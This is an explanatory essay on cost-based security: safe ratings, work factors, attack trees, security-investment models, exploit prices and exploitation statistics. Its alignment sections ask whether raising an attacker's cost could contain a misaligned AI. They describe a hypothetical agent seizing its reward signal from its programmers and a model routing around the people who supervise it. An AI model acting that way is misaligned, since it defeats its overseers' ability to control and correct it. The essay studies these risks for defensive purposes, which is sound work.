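# Raising the attacker's cost: how security works without closing every hole, and whether AI alignment can do the same

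## Attacker cost in security and the question it raises for AI

Computer security is the work of keeping a system under its owner's control while other people try to take that control away. Hardly anyone has managed to write a program of any size without flaws, so for decades defenders have relied on cost-based security, which means trying to make an attack cost more than it is worth to any attacker they can realistically expect. People bank, shop and write to their doctors on software that still contains flaws, and mostly they come to no harm. It is a newer and harder question whether the same approach could protect them from an AI system that pursues goals its developers never intended.

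A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as showing one customer another customer's records. (The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also counts weak procedures and internal controls, so a careless help desk qualifies.) An *exploit* is a working method, usually code, that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access or control. Turning a known flaw into an exploit can take a good deal of skilled work. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for one, so even careful users have no patch to install.

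A *mitigation* makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Firefox, for instance, runs each website in a separate, isolated process called a sandbox. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that draws web pages is still confined to the sandbox and needs another flaw to get out.

### What a safe's rating measures

Makers of safes have long sold security based on the burglar's costs, and they are unusually frank about it. Matt Blaze's *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) points out that a burglar can eventually open any safe, so buyers choose between safes that differ in how long they take to open, what equipment the burglar has to bring, and how much evidence is left afterwards.

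To rate a safe, skilled testers attack a sample in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market, and treat the time they need as the minimum a burglar would need. The highest ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, the main American tester of commercial safes, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) also specify what the attacker may use, from ordinary tools in the lowest class to torches and explosives in the highest. Federal ratings against forced entry are lower, at ten minutes or zero, but Blaze estimates that opening even a zero-minute container outside the laboratory could take an hour or more and would attract considerable attention.

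An hour's resistance is enough if a guard walks past every half hour. So the rating is meaningful only if someone will come by and the burglar wants to be gone before then. Blaze warns that a better tool or technique could substantially cut the time needed to open the safe, so the rated time is a minimum only until someone finds one.

Blaze thought computer scientists could learn from the safe trade, which defines its expected attacker, and the resources that attacker would need, with a precision he found missing from his own field.

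### From the work factor to the price of an exploit

The idea had reached computing well before then. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles that security teachers still use, and added two from physical security that they thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers. One of these two was the *work factor*, the principle of comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of the likely attacker.

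The work an attack requires is sometimes easy to calculate. A password of four letters has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that four letters might be enough against such a person. They also considered an industrial spy or a foreign military with a large computer that could test a million passwords a second. That attacker could try every possibility in under half a second. Whether the password is strong enough therefore depends on the attacker.

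Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt was about everything other than passwords. Attackers can't defeat many protections by trying every possible key. They instead wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the code, and Saltzer and Schroeder saw no reliable way to estimate how long either would take. They also couldn't recommend simply removing the mistakes. Every exercise they knew of to break into general-purpose systems had succeeded, and they wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws.

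Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 list, found that most analysts and developers had nevertheless come to accept the work factor, partly because the field had by then seen enough kinds of vulnerability to apply it beyond passwords and encryption keys. He conceded that work factors for different kinds of flaw often cannot be compared. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server both involve trial and error, for example, but they take very different kinds of effort. Even when a work factor can be measured, as with a cipher, it can be misapplied. In his afterword to the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Blaze cautioned against treating a cipher's work factor as a measure of the whole system that uses it, since an attacker can bypass the cipher by finding a software bug or blackmailing whoever holds the key.

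By 2012 large software companies were saying publicly that they aimed to raise attackers' costs. Brad Arkin, who ran product security at Adobe, told a conference that February, "My goal isn't to find and fix every security bug." He wanted to drive up the cost of writing exploits, and he called perfectly secure code infeasible for programs as large as Adobe's. According to Threatpost's report of the talk, *Driving Up the Cost of Exploit Development Becomes a Key Defensive Strategy*, Adobe and Microsoft were both focusing on mitigations such as sandboxes.

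Arkin's reasoning rested on the difference between the cost of writing an exploit and the cost of reusing it. Writing the first exploit for a new flaw takes great skill, and the people who do it generally have money and technical resources behind them. Adapting that exploit afterwards is easy. He described flaws in Adobe products that drew a few attacks a day until somebody added an exploit to Metasploit, a widely available toolkit. The count then jumped to five thousand a day and kept climbing. Mitigations raise the *one-off cost*, which is what an attacker spends once to develop an attack. They do much less to raise the *per-target cost*, which is what each further victim adds. But an exploit begins to lose value the first time anyone uses it, because the target now has a copy, knowingly or not. If somebody finds that copy, the vendor can write a patch.

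*The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, states the policy most clearly. Software makers had long quietly accepted that bringing exploits to zero was unrealistic, so they tried to make exploits so expensive that only actors with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them. They counted on reluctance to waste such an expensive asset to keep even those actors from using it casually. Ordinary criminals cannot pay for the exploit. A government agency can, but each use might be the last, so the agency saves it for important targets. The policy therefore protects most Firefox users well, though it is rather poor protection for a dissident whose messages a rich state badly wants to read.

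Mozilla said it settled on this policy because a browser has so many places to attack that its makers could never defend them all with the tools they had, while an attacker needs only one gap. It wrote about the policy largely in the past tense, having just used an AI model to find 271 vulnerabilities for a single release.

Arkin and Mozilla describe an aim. Neither gives a figure for how much more expensive exploits became or how many attackers gave up as a result.

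### Alignment and the security mindset

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by adjusting it until it scores well on examples and tests, and a model can score well for reasons they did not have in mind. A *misaligned model* is a trained AI system that pursues something its developers did not intend.

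Such a system need not start out as an enemy. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site about alignment, notes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls that a large "if". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that programmers would steer the agent by controlling its reward signal. Nick Hay, a student of his, observed that AIXI would get still more reward by seizing the signal from the programmers. The agent would then be much like an attacker, even though it was doing what its design specifies and nobody had programmed it to be hostile.

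This is why some people who work on alignment borrow the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how a design could be made to fail and preferring designs that need few assumptions. The phrase comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the alignment problem, developed the idea in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist.

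Yudkowsky's professional starts with some arithmetic. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program misbehave. A random input then has about a one in 10<sup>2300</sup> chance of being a bad one, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. A person who understands the program and wants it to misbehave may still find one. For Yudkowsky, the important fact is that something is selecting for the rare bad inputs, not that it is hostile, and a powerful AI system searching for ways to reach its goal could do the same without meaning any harm.

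His main distinction is between two ways of responding to that kind of pressure. One, *ordinary paranoia*, is the skill of imagining an attack and blocking it. For example, a programmer might picture a thief reading the file that stores users' passwords, then encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the machine. Hiding seven keys instead of one would add little protection, because the thefts are not independent. A thief who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will collect the other keys the same way. Extra hiding places also require more code, which may contain the flaw that lets the thief in.

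Someone with the full security mindset is bothered by the assumption that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that doesn't need it. The usual answer is to store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. It no longer holds the passwords, so a thief who reads the file gets nothing the computer would accept as one. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence, but he wants the first line to be something that is supposed to just work.

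Yudkowsky's argument partly rejects the spirit of cost-based security. He has little patience with a series of weak barriers, each of which might hold. Applied to AI, his rule is that developers should not run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then rely on barriers to make it fail. But hashing still depends partly on the attacker's cost. A thief with the file can hash guesses and look for a match, and if the passwords had four letters, Saltzer and Schroeder's million guesses a second would find them as quickly as before. Not storing the passwords removes the easy attack but leaves one whose difficulty depends on how good the passwords are. Yudkowsky's security professional promises only "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break", which is much like rating a safe by how long it takes to break into.

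### If the attacker is a model

Cost-based security works when the attacker has to pay, gets tired, fears capture and has other targets. Defenders seldom had to state these conditions because nearly all their attackers met them. Which of the conditions still hold if the attacker is an AI model?

Raising the attacker's cost already looks doubtful as a defense when a person directs the model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that a freely downloadable model produced a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, so such an attack doesn't require an unlimited budget. A misaligned model acting for itself has no wages to forgo, and it may be running on computers that its own developer pays for. It might still have something to lose by trying, but it isn't clear whether that would deter it as a financial cost deters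 a person.

The four-letter password was adequate against a person at a terminal because people get tired of guessing. A model doesn't tire, even after ten thousand guesses, but its developers can limit how long it runs and how many attempts it gets. Those limits may have to stop the guessing that fatigue used to stop.

Fear of capture works only if somebody notices the attack and the attacker minds the penalty. The other principle that Saltzer and Schroeder took from physical security concerns detection. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet will not keep a thief out, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They doubted that this would carry over to computers, where a clever attacker can erase the traces. Developers can't imprison a model, but they can shut it down or retrain it. Whether that deters a misaligned model depends on its goals, which its developers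 failed to set correctly.

A decent lock also protects a house by making a neighbour's house with a worse lock the easier target, since most burglars want money and do not much care whose. Security people call this shift to another target *displacement*, and much everyday protection depends on it. A misaligned model, however, might care very much whose control it escapes. If the particular people who supervise it stand between it and its goal, a softer target elsewhere is useful only if it offers a way round them.

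## How an attacker weighs cost against gain

Defenders can seldom say how often a particular attack will happen. Floods and ordinary thefts leave statistics behind, but somebody may try to steal one company's secrets once, or never. It is often easier to estimate whether the attempt would be worth anyone's while. The economist Gary Becker modelled in 1968 how a rational criminal would weigh a crime, and security researchers later adapted his reasoning to computers. Put simply, attacking a target pays when

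*p·G > F/N + m + q·S*

The left side is the attacker's expected gain from one target, where *G* is the gain from a successful attack and *p* is the chance of success. The right side is the attacker's expected cost. *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack, *N* is the number of targets that cost is spread across, and *m* is the per-target cost. In the last term, *q* is the chance of capture and *S* is the penalty in money or its equivalent.

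*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) works through an example in which an attack's expected gain is close to its cost. The attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of winning $150,000, so the expected gain is $15,000. Without punishment, the attacker would make $1,000 on average. The paper then adds a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty after a success and a 10% chance of a $10,000 penalty after a failure. These penalties cost the attacker $1,100 on average, so the attack loses $100. A defender who cannot make this system harder to break into could still protect it by catching a few more attackers.

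Attackers differ in the risks they will accept. Schneier (1999) observes in *Attack Trees* that organised criminals may accept prison and terrorists may accept death, while bored graduate students usually won't do anything illegal. A penalty that deters the students may therefore have little effect on the others.

The gain is also often much smaller than the victim's loss. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, notes that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out in a form the bank can't take back. He thinks this step limits the fraud more than stealing passwords does. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only about $2.7 million.

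### Sharing the one-off cost among targets

Suppose an attack has an expected gain of $200 per target, perhaps from a one-in-ten chance of $2,000. If it costs $50 per target and the attacker faces no penalty, each target contributes $150 towards the one-off cost of developing the attack. If development costs $700,000, the attacker needs about 4,667 targets to recover it, so the attack makes sense only against widely used software. If development costs $20,000, 134 targets are enough, and an attacker could make money from a program that a few hundred dentists use.

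Raising the cost per target has a more drastic effect. At $190 per target, the $700,000 attack needs 70,000 targets to break even, and at $200 no number is enough. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked barely raises its cost. Attacks that need human effort for each victim are not scalable, and he puts most known types of attack in this group.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) explains that a thief weighs the cost of an exploit against the total loot from every organisation that runs the same program. A firm that considers only its own data can therefore easily misjudge its risk. If it holds $100,000 worth of data and a new exploit for its email program would cost $700,000, it still can't conclude that it is safe.

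But thieves can't choose *N* freely, because each use of an exploit may expose it. Schechter and Smith first consider a thief who robs one victim after another until somebody notices the method and the software maker issues a patch. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect about 100 uses. In general, the exploit is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that one use exposes it. Doubling that chance halves the exploit's value, even if the police never catch anyone. With the $150 margin above, the $700,000 exploit is profitable only if fewer than one use in about 4,667 exposes it, while the $20,000 exploit is profitable even if one use in 134 does. This assumes that victims install the patch, but Schechter and Smith concede that many are slow to do so, which leaves the exploit with some value after its discovery.

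A thief can also automate the attack and hit everyone before a patch is ready. But if one victim raises the alarm, the thief may lose all the loot. Suppose each extra victim holds the same amount and adds one percentage point to that risk. On Schechter and Smith's reasoning, the thief should stop at about 50 victims, because after that the added risk to the existing loot outweighs the gain from the next victim. They warn that identical defences weaken this limit, because once an attack has got past a standard product at one company, trying it against the same product elsewhere adds little risk.

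An attacker also has to find people worth attacking. Herley considers an attacker who must spend effort on each target and needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, when only one person in 10,000 would yield a profit. The attacker needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable people as among the rest. He cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who don't, even though doctors have had decades of data to work with. Many people with weak defences and money in the bank therefore escape because picking them out would take too much effort.

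### The cheapest route in

So far the attack has had a single cost, but most systems offer several ways in. Schneier's attack trees compare them, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. The cost of reaching the goal is that of the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of all the branches if the attacker needs every one.

Suppose a company holds something worth $200,000 to an attacker, who could get it in three ways. Stealing an employee's password costs $5,000, and going through a supplier costs $40,000. Going through the web browser requires two exploits, one for $300,000 and one for $400,000, for a total of $700,000. The cost of breaking into the company is the lowest of the three, $5,000.

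The company now improves its password protection until that route costs $90,000, 18 times as much as before. But the cost of breaking into the system rises only to $40,000, because the attacker switches to the supplier route, an example of displacement within a single victim. The attacker still makes $160,000, and strengthening the browser would not change that. To make the attack unprofitable, the company has to raise the cost of both the password and supplier routes above $200,000. The browser route is already too expensive for an attacker who wants only this prize, but it would become profitable if the same exploits worked against three more companies with as much to steal.

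Schneier gives the example of a safe that an attacker without special equipment can open most cheaply with a $20,000 bribe. Raising the salary of the person who could be bribed might increase the bribe needed to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack would rise only to $60,000, presumably the cost of hiring thugs to threaten that person.

A defender can avoid this displacement by raising the cost of a step that every route shares. Buldas and colleagues describe a software company that fears a competitor will steal its unfinished code and release a product first. The competitor could bribe a programmer, break in over the network or burgle the office, but would still have to turn the code into a product, at an estimated cost of about $1 million. That expense adds to the cost of even the cheapest theft. Similarly, the difficulty of getting money out of a stolen bank account protects customers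 however the thief got the password.

Buldas and colleagues also improve on Schneier's rule for alternatives. A rational attacker wants the most profitable route, which may not be the cheapest. If the $5,000 password theft had only a 2% chance of yielding the $200,000, it would lose $1,000 on average, while the $40,000 supplier route with a 50% chance would gain $60,000. A defender who looked only at costs would protect against the password theft and overlook the supplier route. Buldas and colleagues therefore carry chances and penalties up the tree along with costs, and choose between alternatives by expected profit. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, later showed that this simpler calculation never overstates the attacker's expected profit but may understate it, so a defender could judge a system safe when attacking it would be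 profitable. Their exact method avoids this error, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

The figure at the top of a tree is close to what Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, calls the *cost to break*. This is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. He wanted software makers to measure it by offering money. A company that buys a working exploit for a rival's product for $10,000 has shown that the rival's cost to break is at most $10,000, since a criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same price. To set a lower bound on its own product's cost to break, the company offers a standing reward for each new vulnerability and fixes what people report until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to do so.

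The floor is less reliable than the ceiling because it depends on capable people hearing about the reward and preferring it to other offers, and a broker who resells exploits may well pay more. Schechter suggests that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That condition usually fails for software that thousands of firms run.

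### How much a defender should spend

The defender has a calculation to do as well. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information, and many researchers still start from their answer. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with the present defences, *L* the loss from a breach, and *s(z)* the chance that remains after the firm spends a further *z*. The net benefit of spending is

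*(v − s(z))·L − z*

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *s*, Gordon and Loeb proved that this point is never above *vL/e*, where *e* is about 2.718, or about 37% of the firm's expected loss.

To see why the figure is so low, suppose a firm faces a 50% chance of a $1 million breach, an expected loss of $500,000. Spending $125,000 on security halves the chance to 25%, and spending another $125,000 lowers it to about 17%. The first $125,000 reduces the expected loss by $250,000, but the second reduces it by only about $83,000, less than it costs. If the chance falls smoothly in this pattern, the firm does best to spend $125,000, a quarter of its expected loss, and accept the remaining 25% chance of a breach.

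The 37% is an upper limit, not a recommendation, and it rests on several assumptions that Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) set out in *Investing in Cybersecurity*. The firm has to know its losses and its chances of a breach, each extra dollar must do less good than the one before, and no amount of money can bring the chance of a breach to zero. The original model also leaves out the harm that one firm's breach does to other people, so a firm that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less than would be best for everyone. The best level of spending does not always rise with vulnerability. It can be better to spend more on a moderately exposed database than on a badly exposed one, if the money does more good there.

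Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling held for every function that met their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) showed that it did not, by constructing cases that met all their conditions but in which the firm should spend nearly 50% of its expected loss. When he dropped one technical requirement about how smoothly the chance of a breach changes, the figure could come arbitrarily close to 100%.

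If $480,000 would remove virtually all of a $500,000 expected loss, and each dollar did about as much good as the last, a firm should spend nearly the whole sum. Defences that can almost eliminate a threat behave more like this than like Gordon and Loeb's two families of functions. Mathematicians have since proved the 37% rule for a wider class, the log-convex functions, in which each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A firm would have to measure whether a real defence belongs to that class.

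Willemson also noticed a larger gap in Gordon and Loeb's model. Security spending can make an attack more expensive as well as less likely to succeed, but the model has no attacker whose costs could rise. Ebel and Mitra (2023) added such an attacker in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*. In their model, the defender spends first, then the attacker sees how strong the system is and makes as many attempts as are worth paying for.

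In one of their illustrations, a breach costs the defender ten units of money and gains the attacker ten. Each attempt costs the attacker one unit and at first has a 75% chance of success. Gordon and Loeb's rule, applied to a single attempt, would have the defender spend about 1.7 units, which cuts the chance of success per attempt to 27%. But Ebel and Mitra's attacker would respond by making three or four attempts instead of two, and would get in about 69% of the time. The defender does better to spend about 6.9 units, which lowers the chance per attempt to below 10%, so that a rational attacker doesn't try at all. Ebel and Mitra call this sum the *price of deterrence*. It is high compared with what the 37% rule recommends, but it deters attacks entirely, and spending half as much might achieve very little.

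In some of Ebel and Mitra's other cases, deterrence costs too much, and the defender should spend a moderate amount or nothing. Their attacker also pays only for attempts. They left large fixed costs for later work, although browser makers were trying to impose a large one-off cost.

The timing of a firm's security spending also matters, because attacks often come in bursts, for instance after the discovery of a new vulnerability. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack makes more attacks likely for a while, and let the firm adjust its spending as attacks arrive. In their simulations, adjusting spending this way did significantly better than fixing it in advance.

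### Does an attacker need only one hole?

Every large program has at least one vulnerability left in it. Security people like to say that one is all an attacker needs, so defenders have to be perfect. If that were the whole truth, there would be little point in calculating an attacker's costs.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) supported the saying with numbers. He imagined Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian, who has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian has ten million hours of testing a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs, which gives a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson's own rates actually give 10,000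 bugs and a 1% chance, so Brian's disadvantage is larger than Anderson calculated.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but their combined effort is still far less than Brian's. A single improvement, such as a new compiler, might remove a large share of the dangerous bugs at once. Designers could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find its bugs, though Anderson doubted that the software market would reward them for it.

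The argument is strong for Brian, but his situation is unusual. Paddy wants one particular list, and Anderson's example ignores the value of Paddy's time and any fear of being caught. Most computer users don't face an attacker like that. Herley points out that with two billion people online, even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. If everyone needed perfect defences, it would be hard to explain why most people ignore most security advice without regularly coming to harm.

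In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor (2018) objects to the saying that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once, because it makes finding and fixing bugs look like a security team's only job. Sandboxes make an attack more expensive without removing any bugs. Monitoring doesn't remove bugs either, but it can reverse the saying, because the defender needs to notice only one mistake by an attacker inside the network. Gaynor considers defenders to be winning as long as finding and exploiting a vulnerability undetected costs more than the assets are worth.

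Attack trees help show where each side is right. An attacker with several alternative routes needs only one, so the defender has to worry about all of them. But if a route has several required steps, the defender can close it by blocking any one step. Anderson later gave a more mixed picture in *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. He wrote that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, which fits the old saying, but that testing may depend on everyone's combined effort and some security on the work of one very good architect.

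Gaynor admits that reasoning about an attacker's costs can lead even a careful team to judge a weak system secure enough if the team underestimates its attackers. For example, it might plan for amateurs and then be attacked by Russian military intelligence. He finds developers especially prone to overrating their mitigations, and wants teams to measure how hard a system is to break by having skilled people attack it, as safe makers do.

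### When one break-in makes the next cheaper

Such tests don't remove a difficulty that Thomas Dullien, then at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, raised a year before Gaynor's essay. In the conference talk *Repeated vs. single-round games in security*, Dullien (2017) argued that defenders estimate the cost of attacks as if each happened only once. He proposed asking what the next bug, exploit or break-in costs an attacker who has already managed several.

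He estimated that learning the code of a modern browser takes one to four months, and said that bugs are not scarce after that. Much of the effort that seems to go into an exploit is time its writer spent learning. A researcher who takes six months to find a first serious vulnerability may find the second much faster, so it would be a mistake to value each one at six months' work. An attacker who has learned to get past one mitigation can also often reuse the method on similar bugs in the same program.

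Dullien thought this could make some mitigations backfire. A high cost of getting started mainly drives away hobbyists, who might have reported the bugs they found. Professionals pay it once and then face less competition for the remaining bugs. He suspected that defenders had thereby improved the long-term business of people who sell zero-days, though he offered no measurements and described his cost curves as illustrations. The cost of each new bug also eventually rises in simple, well-maintained software, such as the remote-login program OpenSSH, because bugs become scarce.

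Attackers can also save money by exploiting the connections between organisations. Companies install their suppliers' updates and give contractors access to their networks, and those suppliers and contractors trust others in turn. Dullien says the number of systems an attacker can reach at almost no further cost grows exponentially with the number the attacker already controls. That is too strong as a general law, since the growth has to stop somewhere and a company can limit what its suppliers can reach. But these connections still matter in the $200,000 example, where the company estimated that an attack through its supplier would cost $40,000. An attacker who broke into that supplier last year to rob somebody else has already spent most of that sum, and the company may have no way of knowing.

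## Evidence on how real attackers respond to cost

An attacker who weighs cost against gain should leave most vulnerabilities alone, and records of real attacks suggest that attackers do. Only about 6% of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in CVE, a catalogue shared by researchers and software makers, have ever shown signs of exploitation, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a range of 5% to 7%. Attackers also don't simply pick the flaws that would do the most damage. Cyentia examined a scoring system that predicts which vulnerabilities attackers will use, and found that a firm using the predictions could cover the same risk with a sixth of the work needed to fix every vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10.

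The share is lower for recent vulnerabilities, partly because attackers have had less time to use them. Bettini (2026) reported that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, had confirmed attacks on 1% of the vulnerabilities from 2025.

A larger supply of vulnerabilities has not yet brought a matching rise in attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the same period. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, and attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. If a shortage of vulnerabilities had been holding attackers back, a 45% increase should have led to a larger rise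 in exploitation. But Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so attacks may still increase to match.

All these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and these recorded attacks on only 61 of Garrity's 495 vulnerabilities. Seventy-nine sources supplied the first reports of exploitation. Totals also vary between reports. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 256 exploited vulnerabilities for 2025, while *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 884, partly because Garrity included older vulnerabilities that attackers first used that year.

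Even if observers had missed four out of every five exploited vulnerabilities, the share exploited would be 30% instead of 6%, and attackers would still have ignored most of the catalogue. The bigger problem is that the missing cases are probably not typical. A spy who uses a flaw against three people leaves far fewer traces than a criminal who uses one against a million, so the figures describe criminals better than spies.

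Attackers may also ignore a vulnerability that would cost little to exploit, because hardly anyone runs the program or because it gives access to nothing worth stealing. The shares fit an attacker who compares cost with gain, but they can't show whether high cost or low gain kept the attacker away.

### Why attackers keep an old exploit

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, looked for more direct signs of the attacker's costs. They modelled criminals who attack computers in bulk, and who spend a lot to develop an exploit but very little to keep using it. Income from the exploit falls slowly as victims install patches, so it is more profitable to put off developing a new one until the old one earns little.

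The model also predicts which vulnerabilities the attacker will ignore. Suppose an exploit works on 100,000 computers and earns a dollar from each. A second exploit for the same version of the program would cost another $20,000 but add almost no revenue, because it would reach mostly the same computers. An exploit for a different version, installed on 50,000 other computers, could earn as much as $50,000 more. A "work-averse" attacker should therefore use one reliable exploit per version and ignore that version's other flaws.

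To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attack records that the antivirus maker Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, with up to three years of history for each. They matched each attack to the vulnerability it targeted, then compared pairs of attacks on similar machines. The second attack could target the same vulnerability as the first, a vulnerability in another version of the program, or a different vulnerability in the same version. The model predicts that the first case will be the most common and the last the least common.

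Repeats came out well ahead for every type of software. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins, but the results for servers were too close to rank, and for Internet Explorer the order was reversed. The researchers traced that reversal to a single pair of flaws in version 7 of the browser. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second had taken almost no work to write. Without that pair, the predicted order returned. Explaining an exception after finding it is always a little suspicious, but this one fits the theory, because the attackers used a second flaw in the same version when doing so took almost no extra work.

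Attackers were also slow to replace exploits that worked. About 800 days passed before an attacked machine was as likely to be attacked again through a new vulnerability as through the old one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated the working life of an exploit at about two years. Both results come from the same Symantec data platform, so they are not independent.

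Another possible explanation is that few people can write good exploits, and they are too busy to write more rather than unwilling. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because several sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not rule it out without watching exploit writers at work. Attackers may also have trouble finding reliable suppliers for the other parts of an attack. In the main statistical test, the model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The data are also old (July 2013), and the researchers deliberately left out specialist groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

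The model's most worrying case for a defender is a new exploit that costs almost nothing compared with what it earns. The attacker then has no reason to wait and might as well use every available flaw.

### Attacks that work but don't pay

Many possible attacks need no software flaw. For example, someone who knows your dog's name may be able to guess your bank password. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that such obvious weaknesses do little harm to most internet users because an attacker who goes after people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Learning one dog's name might open one account, but learning a million names would cost far more than the information is worth, since at ten minutes each it would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

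The prices criminals charge one another suggest that stolen access is hard to turn into money. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley cites a market where control of a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries sold for $100 to $180, or 10 to 18 cents per computer. Stolen bank logins reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts. Buyers would have bid these prices up if they could easily have profited from the access. Herley also observes that spam would overwhelm all other traffic if it were truly free to send.

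This evidence is about attackers who want money. We can infer little from it about a jealous former partner, who needs to get into only one account and already knows personal details, such as the dog's name, that could help.

### What exploit prices measure

Most attackers don't publish their accounts, but some of the brokers that buy exploits publish price lists. These brokers mostly resell exploits to governments and don't tell the software maker about the flaw. Their offers for iPhone exploits have risen steeply. *Forbes* estimated in 2012 that one was worth $100,000 to $250,000. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that the broker Zerodium had tripled its offer from $500,000 to $1.5 million. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that by 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab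 Emirates, was offering $5 million to $7 million, and that its top offer for any phone exploit had risen from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million.

The increase then seems to have stopped for a while. In 2026 ForkLog's *The zero-day market* still found Crowdfense offering up to $7 million for the iPhone and $5 million for Android. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which compiles brokers' public price lists as of early 2026, shows how much the offers vary by target:

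| Target of the exploit | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the owner | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the owner | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Firefox on a desktop computer | $300,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

Better defences explain part of the rise, because they leave fewer people able to supply an exploit and so buyers have to offer more. Zerodium gave this reason in September 2019, when it first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits. It said in a statement, quoted by Security Affairs, that Google and Samsung had made complete Android exploits "very hard and time consuming" to develop. In a memo, CERT-EU (2019), the security team for the European Union's institutions, called Android's improving security a possible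 cause, but also pointed to the release of Android 10.

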